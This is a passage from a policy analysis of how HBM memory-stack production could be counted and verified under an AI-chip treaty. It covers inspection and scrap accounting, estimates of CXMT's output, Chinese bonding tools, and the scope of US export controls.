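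The analogy with nuclear material is imperfect, partly because finished stacks are easier to count. Much fissile material is powder, liquid or gas, which inspectors have to measure. No measurement is exact, so the IAEA expects the balance at a bulk plant to be slightly off. For plutonium reprocessing, it puts the uncertainty at 1% (one standard deviation). The same uncertainty in a count of 10 million stacks would be 100,000 stacks, enough for 12,500 accelerators. But stacks are separate items, like sealed fuel assemblies in a store. For items, the IAEA expects the balance to be exact and investigates any discrepancy.

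HBM is harder to account for in other ways. The IAEA's rules for items assume that they stay intact while on site, but a memory plant cuts each wafer into hundreds of dies and then combines dies from many wafers. Scrap is also a bigger problem, because an inspector can measure the uranium in scrap, while a failed HBM stack may look exactly like a good one until someone tests it.

Stacks are also much easier to smuggle than the missiles in earlier arms treaties. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile as it left certain plants. A million HBM stacks weigh only about 220 kilograms and, without packing material, would fill less than 100 litres. Monitors at the gates could help detect a bonder but would be much less reliable for detecting stacks.

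Memory plants run continuously, so a single annual count would give a cheat many months to move stacks. For high-throughput bulk plants, the IAEA has a method called near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps data on each item and makes them available almost immediately. A memory company could do something similar with its production and test databases.

The first year's opening balance would be especially difficult because it has to include stacks made before the agreement. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu had stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks before the December 2024 shipment of 7 million. An account that starts with new production would leave out whatever remains of those stacks.

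### How a false yield hides good stacks

A company can make its records balance by counting good stacks as failures. Suppose the company declares 10 million good stacks at 70% yield but actually achieves 75%.

| | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks started | 14,285,714 | 14,285,714 |
| Good stacks shipped to declared customers | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Failed stacks | 4,285,714 | 3,571,428 |
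| Good stacks diverted | 0 | 714,286 |

The missing 714,286 stacks would equip about 89,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Inspectors could check every wafer, bonder log and shipment and find nothing wrong, because all of those figures are true. Only the reported number of failures is false, so inspectors have to check scrap and test records as carefully as shipments.

The number of hidden stacks follows from the declared output and the two yields:

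hidden stacks = declared good stacks × (true yield ÷ declared yield − 1)

Each percentage point of yield in the example corresponds to about 143,000 stacks. The same five-point error hides more stacks when the declared yield is lower, with 1 million hidden at 50% and about 556,000 at 90%. New products are therefore a particular risk, since their yields often start low and change quickly, and outsiders have little basis for judging what is normal.

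Inspectors can catch a large diversion by asking to see the scrap. In the example, one in six of the stacks on the scrap list is missing. If inspectors pick 20 serial numbers at random from the list and ask to see those stacks, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the plant keeps its failed stacks, preferably in sealed containers, until inspectors have checked them. Nuclear inspectors already rely on seals, and Scher and colleagues quote an IAEA figure of more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

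Small diversions are much harder to find this way. Sixteen accelerators, roughly the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster, need only 128 stacks at eight each, or about one in every 33,000 on the scrap list. Inspectors would have to check about 100,000 failed stacks to have a 95% chance of finding one of them missing. To rule out a diversion of that size, they would need to account for every failed stack and watch its destruction. This is probably feasible because a machine could read the serial numbers, though a stack too damaged for the machine to read would have to be identified another way.

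The scrap also has to match the test records. A dishonest company could hide good stacks in the scrap store until the inspectors had gone. To prevent this, inspectors could retest a sample of the scrap and compare the results with the original ones. They could also copy data directly from the test machines as each stack goes through, so that nobody could later change a pass to a fail. The production-line instruments in Baker's sketch could serve this purpose.

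The agreement would also have to define a failed stack. One that misses a customer's speed target might work well in a slower accelerator, and the JEDEC standard provides for repairing some faulty connections after manufacture. A company could honestly reject either kind of stack and later find a use for it. The draft treaty treats broken and surplus AI chips as working ones until its technical body certifies their destruction. Applying the same rule to stacks would remove most arguments about whether a stack had really failed.

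### Keeping yield confidential

Memory companies guard their yields closely because a customer who knows a supplier's yield can estimate its costs and press for a lower price, and a competitor can see how far ahead or behind it is. According to Wccftech, SK Hynix announced that it had verified a 12-high hybrid-bonded stack but would not disclose the yield. Inspectors might also see how a plant bonds its dies, which would be a concern if they came from a country trying to build its own HBM industry.

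IAEA practice offers a partial way to verify a count without exposing trade secrets. If a state asks, the agency can draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive process step, and inspectors then count only what crosses it. With such a boundary around an HBM bonding line, they could count the dies going in and the stacks and scrap coming out without seeing the temperatures, pressures or materials.

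This would protect the process but not the yield, because anyone who knows how many stacks a plant started and how many were good can calculate the yield. At least some inspectors would therefore have to know it, and the agreement would need to control what they do with it. The records could stay at the plant, and the inspectors could publish only whether the account balances. The draft treaty takes this approach for AI training sites, where inspectors may not remove storage devices or data.

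Companies could also show inspectors only some of their records. Each day a plant could give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, a short code that doesn't reveal their contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. Inspectors could later ask for particular entries and confirm that the plant hadn't rewritten them. They would still need the totals to balance the account, but not a full copy of the production database.

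The companies might not be satisfied with these protections, but they already share some sensitive data with outsiders. According to TrendForce, SK Hynix gives customers validation data to help improve performance. Sharing data with a treaty inspector would be a larger step, because an inspector may be looking for a violation, whereas a customer wants the product to work.

### Where the counted stacks end up

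Even a perfect factory count doesn't show who eventually uses the memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, American export controls covered separate HBM stacks but not HBM already built into a chip. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could easily remove the memory. Because the companies' revenues have returned to normal, SemiAnalysis thinks the practice has been contained. This evidence is indirect, and AI Frontiers argues that the incentive to smuggle HBM remains strong.

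Samsung's production and shipment figures could have been accurate throughout. The packaging records might have looked correct too, since the stacks really did go into packages. To detect this kind of diversion, inspectors have to check that the finished product is a genuine accelerator and follow it to where it is used. Serial numbers would help, because a stack found in a different product from the one in its packaging record would show that someone had moved it. The draft treaty would also ban salvaging parts from decommissioned AI chips without permission.

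Checks at the final site can fail as well. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends comparing the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with export records, and notes that inspectors can't tell what is missing unless they know what should be there. It cites the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China, as an example of how people can fake an on-site inspection. Inspectors should therefore choose the sample themselves and read the serial numbers from the working hardware, including its memory stacks, instead of relying on labels or a list from the owner.

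## Estimating the output of CXMT and other new producers

Inspectors can check yields and scrap only in plants that let them in. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest DRAM maker and the most advanced of the new HBM producers, publishes almost nothing about its HBM. Outsiders must estimate its output from the number of wafers it processes and the share of dies that end up in working stacks. Both figures are uncertain, and the published yields are easy to misread.

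### Who is entering the market

In early 2026 CXMT was still making HBM2, which Korean companies first produced in 2016. Around the start of September, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* adds that two Chinese chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, were testing it. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. 林 (2026), in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*, cites a Morgan Stanley note of 5 December saying that volume production began in November.

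These reports give the same order of events, so CXMT is probably producing HBM3E by now. But they rely on anonymous sources and a bank's own checks, and none includes a stack count. One of Reuters' sources said that in testing the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. Measured speeds are therefore a better basis than the HBM3E standard for converting CXMT's stacks into bandwidth.

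The evidence on other companies is thinner, and much of it is old.

| Company | Product | Reported stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMC, China | HBM made by bonding whole wafers | Planning a line in 2024 | Public tender and press reports |
| YMTC, China (XMC's parent) | DRAM and TSVs for HBM | In development in 2025 | Anonymous sources |
| JHICC, China | HBM2, in a group led by Huawei | In 2024, aiming for production by 2026 | Anonymous sources |
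| Huawei, China | Custom HBM for its Ascend accelerators | Announced in September 2025 | Huawei's own plans |
| Intel and SoftBank's Saimemory | A different kind of stacked memory | Aiming for sales around 2029 | Company announcements |
| Nanya, Taiwan | Custom high-bandwidth memory | Development announced in 2024 | Company announcement |

XMC's tender, which is evidence only of what the company meant to build, described a line with an output of at least 3,000 wafers a month. That figure could count either single memory wafers or finished wafers, each a bonded stack of eight or more. If each wafer has room for 500 dies, the line could start about 2.25 million 8-high stacks a year in the first case and 18 million stacks in the second.

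YMTC is China's main maker of flash memory, which is used for storage. 林 reports an estimate by the broker Nomura that YMTC's capacity will reach about 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Those are flash wafers, so none of them count towards HBM unless YMTC converts lines to DRAM. YMTC does have relevant experience, because it makes flash by bonding whole wafers together. Korean media report that Samsung and SK Hynix have licensed this technology for their own flash.

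AI Frontiers thought that CXMT might make Huawei's custom HBM, or that Huawei might make it with other partners. If CXMT makes the dies, adding separate figures for Huawei and CXMT would count the same memory twice. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) infers from a recent Huawei conference paper that the company's design differs from standard HBM. This is thin evidence, and a design paper doesn't show how many stacks anyone has made, but it suggests that a counting rule tied to the JEDEC standards could miss Huawei's memory.

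Of all these companies, only CXMT has enough published figures for a worked estimate.

### What the reported yields measure

According to Reuters, CXMT's HBM3E yield was about 20% to 30% in October 2026, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. Reuters defines yield as the share of chips coming off a production line that meet specifications, but "chip" could mean a single die or a finished stack.

Two later estimates come from brokers. Morgan Stanley put the yield at about 40%. 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, reports that a Nomura note published two days earlier put it at about 25% after final testing. Nomura's figure therefore includes losses during stacking, but it may leave out dies that failed before stacking, since "after final test" doesn't specify whether the starting count included them.

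HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) puts yield at 30% for the front end, where the plant makes the dies, and 70% for the back end, where it stacks and tests them. Its wording is confused and it names no source for the split, but multiplying the two figures gives 21%, which is close to the overall yield of about 20% that it also reports. At those yields, 240 of 800 memory dies would be good, enough to start 30 eight-high stacks, of which 21 would work.

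The 20% to 30% range most likely covers the whole process, from dies on the wafer to tested stacks. Nomura's 25% is in the middle of that range, and the breakdown fits its lower end. At an overall yield of 25%, 800 dies would produce 25 good stacks. An analyst who mistakenly applied 25% to the dies and then again to the stacks would expect only six.

A die yield of 30% seems low for a company that already makes ordinary DRAM in volume. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis report, estimate that CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit than its larger rivals'. If most of its DDR5 dies failed, the gap would probably be much wider. But HBM dies have to meet stricter speed requirements and survive the TSV process, which may explain why their yield would be lower.

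Low yields at the start of production are normal. 快科技 cites reports that Samsung and SK Hynix began HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of only 10% to 20%. CXMT's yield could also rise quickly, and 林 gives a target of 50% to 70% for the second quarter of 2027. An estimate of 2027 output that used October's yields could easily be half the true figure.

### A low and a high estimate

When a producer discloses little, an analyst can start from its wafers:

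good stacks per month = wafers per month × share used for HBM × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

The total number of wafers is the most certain input. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach about 350,000 a month by the end of 2026, and Nomura gives the same figure. The share used for HBM is much less certain. Wang and colleagues worked out the 2025 figure by comparing their model with CXMT's stock market filings, and the later figures are forecasts.

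| End of year | All wafers per month | HBM wafers per month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

An HBM share of 20% is therefore a forecast for 2028. Applying it to capacity at the end of 2026 would give 70,000 HBM wafers a month, more than twice the estimate for that date. The forecast also depends on the government pushing CXMT to switch to HBM, as Wang and colleagues assume it will. Ordinary DRAM now earns higher margins than HBM, so the company has little commercial reason to switch.

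A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 520 dies of 11 by 11 millimetres, so 500 is a reasonable round number for all the dies on a wafer before testing. CXMT's dies may be larger because its manufacturing process is less advanced. At 12 by 12 millimetres, only about 435 would fit, which would lower every result below by 13%.

At the end of 2026, 30,000 wafers a month would hold 15 million dies. With a die yield of 30%, 4.5 million would be good, enough to start 562,500 eight-high stacks. With a stacking yield of 70%, about 394,000 stacks a month would work, or 4.7 million a year.

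The next table uses a single overall yield instead. The 20% and 30% rows are the low and high ends of Reuters' range, and the 40% row uses Morgan Stanley's figure as if it covered the whole process. For the full years, the calculation assumes the number of HBM wafers grows steadily between year-end figures.

| Overall yield | Stacks made in 2026 | Annual rate at end of 2026 | Stacks made in 2027 |
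|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 million | 4.5 million | 6.4 million |
| 30% | 3.9 million | 6.8 million | 9.6 million |
| 40% | 5.3 million | 9.0 million | 12.8 million |

The figures in the 2026 column are probably too high because they count every HBM wafer as finished stacks in the same year, although wafers take months to process and CXMT started volume production of HBM3E only in November. The company's 17.1 billion yuan HBM stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai has also been delayed from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year. If stacking is the slowest step, finished dies will accumulate, and an estimate based on wafers will exceed actual output.

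The calculation also assumes 8-high stacks, the height HardverFokusz.hu reports. If CXMT made 12-high stacks at the same overall yield, the number of stacks would fall by a third.

### Checking two published estimates

AI Frontiers gives 2026 figures of 7 million Chinese HBM "dies" and about 600,000 accelerators, which are consistent only if "dies" means stacks. The article also describes Samsung's December 2024 shipment as 7 million "chips" in one place and counts it as stacks in another, which supports this reading.

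The wafer figures can't settle the question, because 7 million individual dies would also have been a believable forecast given CXMT's capacity at the time. At the end of 2025 CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM. A year's wafers at that rate would hold 30 million dies, and a die yield of 23% would leave about 7 million good ones.

If the estimate counts stacks, it looks too high for CXMT alone. Seven million 8-high stacks contain 56 million dies, and CXMT's HBM wafers in 2026 would hold about 105 million. CXMT would need an overall yield of 53%, well above even Morgan Stanley's 40%. AI Frontiers included other Chinese producers, expected mostly HBM3 and called its numbers highly uncertain, so the estimate isn't necessarily wrong. But at yields of 20% to 30%, and with AI Frontiers' allowance for packaging losses, CXMT's 2026 output would equip about 230,000 to 345,000 accelerators.

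AI Frontiers' 70% packaging yield is unrelated to SK Hynix's 70% yield for HBM or the 70% reported for CXMT's back end, though the three could be confused. AI Frontiers also applies its packaging yield inconsistently. It says that 13 million stockpiled Samsung stacks could equip about 1.6 million accelerators, which assumes no packaging losses. With the 70% it uses for Chinese HBM, the stockpile would equip about 1.1 million.

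Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 has the opposite problem. The bank expects enough Chinese HBM3E for about 800,000 accelerators, or 6.4 million stacks at eight per accelerator, before packaging losses. That matches the 20% row of the table, although the yield should be far above 20% by then. At an overall yield of 50%, 6.4 million stacks would need only about 17,000 wafers a month, compared with an average of 42,500 in Wang and colleagues' forecast.

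Morgan Stanley may expect fewer HBM wafers, or it may expect the delayed Shanghai plant to limit stacking. Its 40% might also be a stacking yield that leaves out failed dies. Until the bank's wafer and yield assumptions are public, an estimate that combines its yield with SemiAnalysis's wafer count can't be treated as a forecast that both firms support.

### What the stock listing discloses

CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai in 2026, so it now has to publish regular accounts. Its prospectus is helpful on the company as a whole but nearly useless on HBM. According to Liao's *CXMT IPO*, the prospectus lists three plants for 12-inch DRAM wafers and products ranging from DDR4 to LPDDR5X, a type of memory for phones and laptops. SemiAnalysis, quoted in The Investor's *Chinese chipmaker directs $4.4 billion toward conventional memory*, says the prospectus doesn't mention HBM at all.

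The spending plan doesn't mention HBM either. Of its 29.5 billion yuan, 20.5 billion goes to existing wafer lines and DRAM processes, and the rest to research. The omission is weak evidence that CXMT has no large HBM programme, because the company is building the Shanghai plant anyway. The listing also raised much more than the plan covers, 57.92 billion yuan according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026).

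The revenue figures give a rough upper limit on CXMT's HBM sales in 2025. Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026) gives the company's revenue that year as 61.8 billion yuan, or about $8.6 billion. Wang and colleagues say the filings attribute roughly 99% of it to ordinary DRAM, which leaves about $86 million for everything else. If all of that came from 16 GB stacks at $12 per gigabyte, the low end of Epoch AI's price range for HBM2E, CXMT sold about 450,000 stacks. At a higher price, it would have sold fewer. The limit doesn't cover unsold stacks, and because the 99% is rounded, the remainder could be 50% larger.

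The same method will be less informative for 2026, because ordinary DRAM has become so expensive. Wang and colleagues think CXMT's revenue could exceed $50 billion. Selling 2.6 million to 3.9 million 24 GB HBM stacks at the average world price of $13.92 per gigabyte would bring in $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion, or 2% to 3% of $50 billion. CXMT could make several times as much HBM as in 2025 and still report it in a small "other" category.

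The accounts of CXMT's suppliers might offer another clue. Wang and colleagues report that Xinfeng, a packaging and testing company next to CXMT's plant in Hefei, gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. A sudden rise in that revenue would show that CXMT was packaging more memory, but not whether the memory was HBM.

### A small share of the world, a large share of China

A world market of $15 billion to $16 billion in the second quarter of 2026 corresponds to at least 120 million stacks a year. CXMT's estimated rate at the end of 2026, 4.5 million to 9 million stacks a year, is 4% to 8% of that. That range spans 4.5 million stacks a year, but the uncertainty about the three large companies is greater, at about 2 million stacks in a single quarter. Better data on Samsung and SK Hynix would therefore improve an estimate of the world total more than better data on CXMT would.

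The same gap leaves two possible counts of Chinese production, 4.5 million stacks a year or 9 million. At eight stacks each, that is enough for about 560,000 accelerators or 1.1 million, before packaging losses. Adding imported memory makes the error proportionally smaller but doesn't remove it. If, for illustration, Chinese companies still had 5 million stockpiled Samsung stacks, their supply for the year would be between 9.5 million and 14 million.

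Domestic production may not be the largest unknown in China. Morgan Stanley expects over 80% of the AI chips that China ships in 2027 to lack Chinese HBM. It thinks Chinese HBM can supply 800,000 chips. If those make up the rest of the shipments, the total must exceed 4 million, and more than 3.2 million chips would need memory from elsewhere. At eight stacks each, those chips would need over 25 million stacks, nearly twice the 13 million that Chinese companies stockpiled from Samsung.

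Many of those chips probably have fewer stacks or use a cheaper kind of memory. Some may contain smuggled HBM, since Reuters' sources say Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy it through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price. Even an analyst who knew CXMT's exact output would have to find out how much each explanation contributes.

CXMT will matter much more to the world total if its expansion goes as Wang and colleagues forecast. At 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028, it could make 22.5 million 8-high stacks a year at an overall yield of 30%, or 52.5 million at SK Hynix's 70%. The difference of 30 million stacks is a quarter of the world's estimated output in mid-2026.

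## Chinese bonding tools and the loss of a complete machine list

CXMT needs bonders as well as wafers, and outsiders have learned most of what they know about bonders from the companies that sell them. Hanmi, ASMPT and Besi publish accounts, ship machines across borders and send engineers to their customers' plants. When a Chinese company builds a bonder for a Chinese memory maker, analysts lose all three sources of information.

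A machine list sets an upper limit on output only if it is complete, so even a few missing machines matter. Chinese toolmakers have announced several bonders suitable for HBM, but no public evidence shows a memory company using one in volume. An analyst can't count these machines or safely assume that none are in use.

### What outsiders lose and what remains

A Korean bonder sold to China appears in Korean customs data with a date and a value, but a Chinese bonder trucked from Beijing to Hefei appears in no other country's trade data. Its service engineers know where it is and whether it is running, as Hanmi's do for its machines at SK Hynix, but they work under the Chinese government, which might want to hide it.

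Some weaker evidence remains. Publicly traded Chinese toolmakers describe new products in their reports, though they can leave out the buyer or the number sold. Tenders show what a plant intends to buy. Patents can show how a machine works, including how many bonding heads it has, but not how many machines the company built.

The number of imported parts could set an upper limit on domestic bonder production. If each bonder needs two foreign motion stages, which position the dies, and foreign suppliers shipped 60, the toolmaker could have built at most 30 bonders. This limit doesn't hold if the toolmaker makes its own stages. U-Precision, a Beijing company that sells bonders, also makes precision motion systems, according to a company description reposted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a defence forum discussion.

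Inspectors admitted by consent could still count the machines, but the toolmaker's records would no longer be an independent check, because the plant and the toolmaker would be under the same government. Inspectors would therefore also need access to the toolmakers' factories.

### From announcement to volume production

A toolmaker can announce a bonder years before a customer uses it to make HBM for sale. The customer usually tests a machine first, and even a successful test may not lead to a large order.

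Naura, China's largest toolmaker, has the best-documented bonders. 박 (2026) writes in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* that Naura's latest half-year report lists two hybrid bonders for 300-millimetre wafers, one wafer-to-wafer and one die-to-wafer. Naura said the die-to-wafer machine had reached the "customer application stage", a phrase that could mean anything from one machine on trial to several in production.

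U-Precision reportedly delivered a die-to-wafer hybrid bonder to a customer in Wuhan on 4 February 2026. The source is a post by tokenanalyst in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, so this is a lead rather than firm evidence. YMTC and XMC are both based in Wuhan, but the post doesn't name the customer.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* also names Maxwell, which has reportedly developed a hybrid bonder for HBM. The article found no indication of how ready the Chinese tools were for mass production.

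TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) relays a description of PrecisioNext's Loong series as China's only contender in TC bonding. In May 2025 the series had no record in mass production and supported only a few processes, such as bonding with film. CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's mass reflow method instead. That method is less demanding, so it could give a less mature Chinese machine its first opportunity if a toolmaker adapts one.

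Chinese companies are further ahead in other steps of HBM production. Hwatsing has supplied polishing machines to a major Chinese memory maker's HBM line and shipped the first of its new wafer-thinning machines for advanced memory in early 2026. AMEC sells TSV etchers, and a Chinese customer is testing its plasma dicing machine, which separates dies by etching instead of sawing. Zakaria thinks China can probably already make all the TSV equipment it needs, but cautions that toolmakers may exaggerate their specifications. TrendForce's *China's ACM Reportedly Lands Memory Giant Orders* (2025) describes a system from ACM Research that plates TSVs with metal.

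| Company | Announced product | Furthest reported stage | Volume use in HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | Two hybrid bonders | One in use or on trial with a customer | None reported |
| U-Precision | Hybrid bonder | One delivered, according to a forum post | None reported |
| Maxwell | Hybrid bonder | Developed | None reported |
| PrecisioNext | TC bonder | Unproven in mass production in May 2025 | None reported |
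| Hwatsing | Polishing and thinning machines | Polishing machines supplied to an HBM line | Likely for polishing, amount unknown |
| AMEC | TSV etchers, plasma dicing machine | Dicing machine on trial | Unclear for etchers |
| ACM Research | TSV plating system | Orders reported | Unclear |

Chinese bonding tools may be in use even where none are reported, because a memory company that fears American sanctions has little reason to disclose its suppliers, and a Chinese toolmaker may keep quiet to protect its customer.

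The market is also becoming harder to track through company accounts. Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports that China's largest toolmakers are entering hybrid bonding through acquisitions. Export controls limit their customers' ability to shrink transistors, and analysts see denser stacking as one of the few other ways to improve chips. AMEC aims to cover at least 70% of the types of equipment used in advanced packaging within five years, partly through acquisitions. If a large group buys a small bonder maker, it may report the bonder sales only as part of a much larger revenue figure.

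### Domestic tools across the chip industry

The best-known estimates of China's progress cover all chipmaking equipment. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) cites the Chinese research firm ijiwei, which found that domestic tools accounted for about 23% of Chinese chipmakers' equipment spending in 2025. They made up 35% of the equipment installed in Chinese plants, up from 25% a year earlier. The domestic share is rising in etching and deposition but remains low in expensive categories such as advanced lithography.

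These figures are difficult to reconcile. If the number of installed machines grew by 20% in 2025 and nobody removed any old ones, 85% of the new machines would have to be Chinese to raise the Chinese share from 25% to 35%. Chinese companies would have received only 23% of the spending, so the average foreign machine would have cost 19 times as much as the average Chinese one. That difference seems too large, even with lithography included. If 35% were instead the Chinese share of machines installed during the year, the average foreign machine would have cost about 1.8 times as much, which is more believable. But the source describes the figure as covering equipment already in the plants.

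Neither percentage gives the share of bonders. An analyst who knew of 20 foreign bonders and applied the 35% would add about 11 Chinese ones, but the evidence for individual companies is also consistent with a number close to zero.

### What YMTC's flash experience could add

YMTC has far more experience bonding wafers in volume than the companies now announcing hybrid bonders. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production* reports that YMTC has used its wafer-to-wafer process, Xtacking, to mass-produce flash memory for years. The process makes the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then joins the two.

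Making HBM this way would require repeating the join for every layer, thinning the wafers and connecting them with TSVs. Tom's Hardware reports that YMTC's subsidiary XMC is still developing its TSV process and would need DRAM from a company such as CXMT. It also reports that XMC has bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month. XMC's 2024 tender had shown only a plan.

Counting machines is difficult because YMTC already owns wafer bonders. If it moved some from flash to HBM, no vendor would record a sale, and any existing import record would still list them as flash equipment.

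At 10 wafer bonds an hour, and with the same hours and uptime as the earlier example, one such machine could start 4 million 8-high stacks a year. If 95% of the dies were good, about 2.7 million of those stacks would contain no bad memory dies.

However, wafer-to-wafer bonding works only with a high die yield. At the 30% die yield reported for CXMT, only about one 8-high stack in 15,000 would contain eight good dies, so the same machine would produce roughly 260 good stacks a year. Repair circuits could rescue some dies, but far too few to make this practical. For now, YMTC's knowledge of surface preparation and alignment is probably more useful for die-to-wafer bonding, which lets the plant select good dies first. YMTC's wafer bonders would become a much greater concern if CXMT's die yield approached 90%, because at that yield 43% of 8-high stacks would have no bad dies.

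China's government appears to consider this technology worth protecting. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes a draft rule that would require Beijing's approval to export wafer-bonding technology for flash and DRAM. The rule doesn't cover finished chips.

### What American law covers

Analysts disagree about whether American export controls cover the bonding equipment used for HBM. Zakaria wrote in late 2025 that the controls did not restrict it, and AI Frontiers wrote in February 2026 that they did not target equipment for hybrid bonding. Other reports describe HBM equipment as controlled. This is partly because the law controls some machines by type and others by recipient.

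The controls by type come mainly from BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule requires a licence to send China a TSV etcher that meets three conditions:

- It etches silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute.
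- The depth of its holes varies by no more than 2% across a wafer.
- It can make holes at least 10 times as deep as they are wide.

The rule also created two new equipment categories, 3B993 and 3B994, and neither includes bonders. Die bonders appear by name only in an older category, 3B991, which covers certain machines with a placement accuracy finer than 10 micrometres for "hybrid integrated circuits". These are circuits that combine several components, and the term is unrelated to hybrid bonding. The category carries only anti-terrorism controls, which don't by themselves require a licence for China. An HBM bonder that doesn't fit the 3B991 definition may not be on the control list.

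The controls based on the recipient are stricter. They cover specially marked companies on the Entity List, the American list of restricted foreign organisations, and any plant in China that makes advanced chips. BIS's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls* explains that, under a January 2025 change, DRAM counts as advanced if it has more than 3,000 TSVs per die. DRAM can also qualify through its cell size or memory density. A CXMT plant that makes HBM dies could therefore be covered even though CXMT isn't on the Entity List.

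Whether a foreign-made bonder going to such a plant needs an American licence depends on the route and the seller. The next table assumes the bonder falls in category 3B991 and, like almost all modern machines, contains a chip made with American technology.

| Shipped from | Seller's headquarters | American licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | South Korea | No |
| Japan or the Netherlands | Japan or the Netherlands | No |
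| Singapore | The Netherlands | No |
| Singapore | Singapore or the United States | Yes |

Hanmi could therefore ship a bonder from South Korea without an American licence, while ASMPT might need a licence to ship a similar machine from Singapore. BIS also says the January change extended its end-use controls, and its limits on help from Americans, to more DRAM plants. It is less certain whether these rules cover a separate building used only for stacking, because they depend on where the advanced chips are made.

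The December 2024 rule generally requires a licence for any item on the control list that a supplier sends to China for making listed chip tools, including those in 3B991. A controlled component for a Chinese bonder might therefore need a licence when a complete Korean bonder would not. BIS also added Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List in the same package.

No later rule appears to have added HBM bonders by type. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, deals with data centres, chip exports to five more countries and checks on chip designers. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the same main changes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Zakaria and AI Frontiers were therefore right that the rules did not single out HBM bonders, but that does not mean every bonder could be shipped to every Chinese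 plant without a licence.

In May 2025 TrendForce relayed, as a rumour, a claim by EE Times China that Hanmi had told Chinese customers it would stop shipping TC bonders. American rules did not require a general halt to Hanmi's shipments from South Korea, so if the claim was true, the company may have acted under political pressure or for commercial reasons. Without confirmation, an analyst shouldn't assume that Hanmi's sales to China fell to zero.

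### How unknown bonders widen the range

Suppose a Chinese HBM plant has 20 foreign TC bonders, all listed in vendors' records. With the same speed, hours, uptime and yield as in the earlier 100-machine example, each could make 280,000 good 8-high stacks a year, for a total of 5.6 million.

The plant may also have Chinese bonders that outsiders cannot count. The next table assumes these bonders work as fast as the foreign ones. It also assumes the plant receives 30,000 HBM wafers a month, the forecast for CXMT at the end of 2026, with 500 dies on each wafer.

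| Chinese bonders | Limit set by bonders | Maximum output at 30% die yield | Maximum output at 60% die yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 million | 4.7 million | 5.6 million |
| 10 | 8.4 million | 4.7 million | 8.4 million |
| 20 | 11.2 million | 4.7 million | 9.5 million |

At a die yield of 30%, the hidden machines do not affect output, because the plant runs out of good dies before the foreign bonders reach their limit. At 60%, output could range from 5.6 million to almost 9.5 million stacks. The difference would equip about 480,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, before packaging losses.

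Fourteen Chinese bonders could reach the top of that range, or 28 at half the speed. At Hanmi's typical price of 3 billion won each, 14 machines would cost about $29 million, which would be easy to miss in a large toolmaker's total revenue. Better information about CXMT's wafers and die yield would therefore help more now than a better count of its bonders, but that will change if yields improve.

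### Controlling the tools or seeing them

Supporters of tighter controls want to slow China's production of AI chips. AI Frontiers recommends restrictions on hybrid bonders, plasma dicing machines and tools that measure how well layers line up. It also recommends that the Netherlands stop ASML from servicing its lithography machines in China. Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues for closing gaps in allied controls, noting that ASML has serviced equipment in China and Tokyo Electron has sold key inputs there. The chairmen of two US House committees have also asked for wider restrictions on chipmaking tools, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026).

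These measures could reduce output, but they would also leave outsiders with less information. A ban gives Chinese memory companies a stronger reason to help domestic toolmakers improve their machines. Ending foreign service would remove the engineers who know which imported machines still work.

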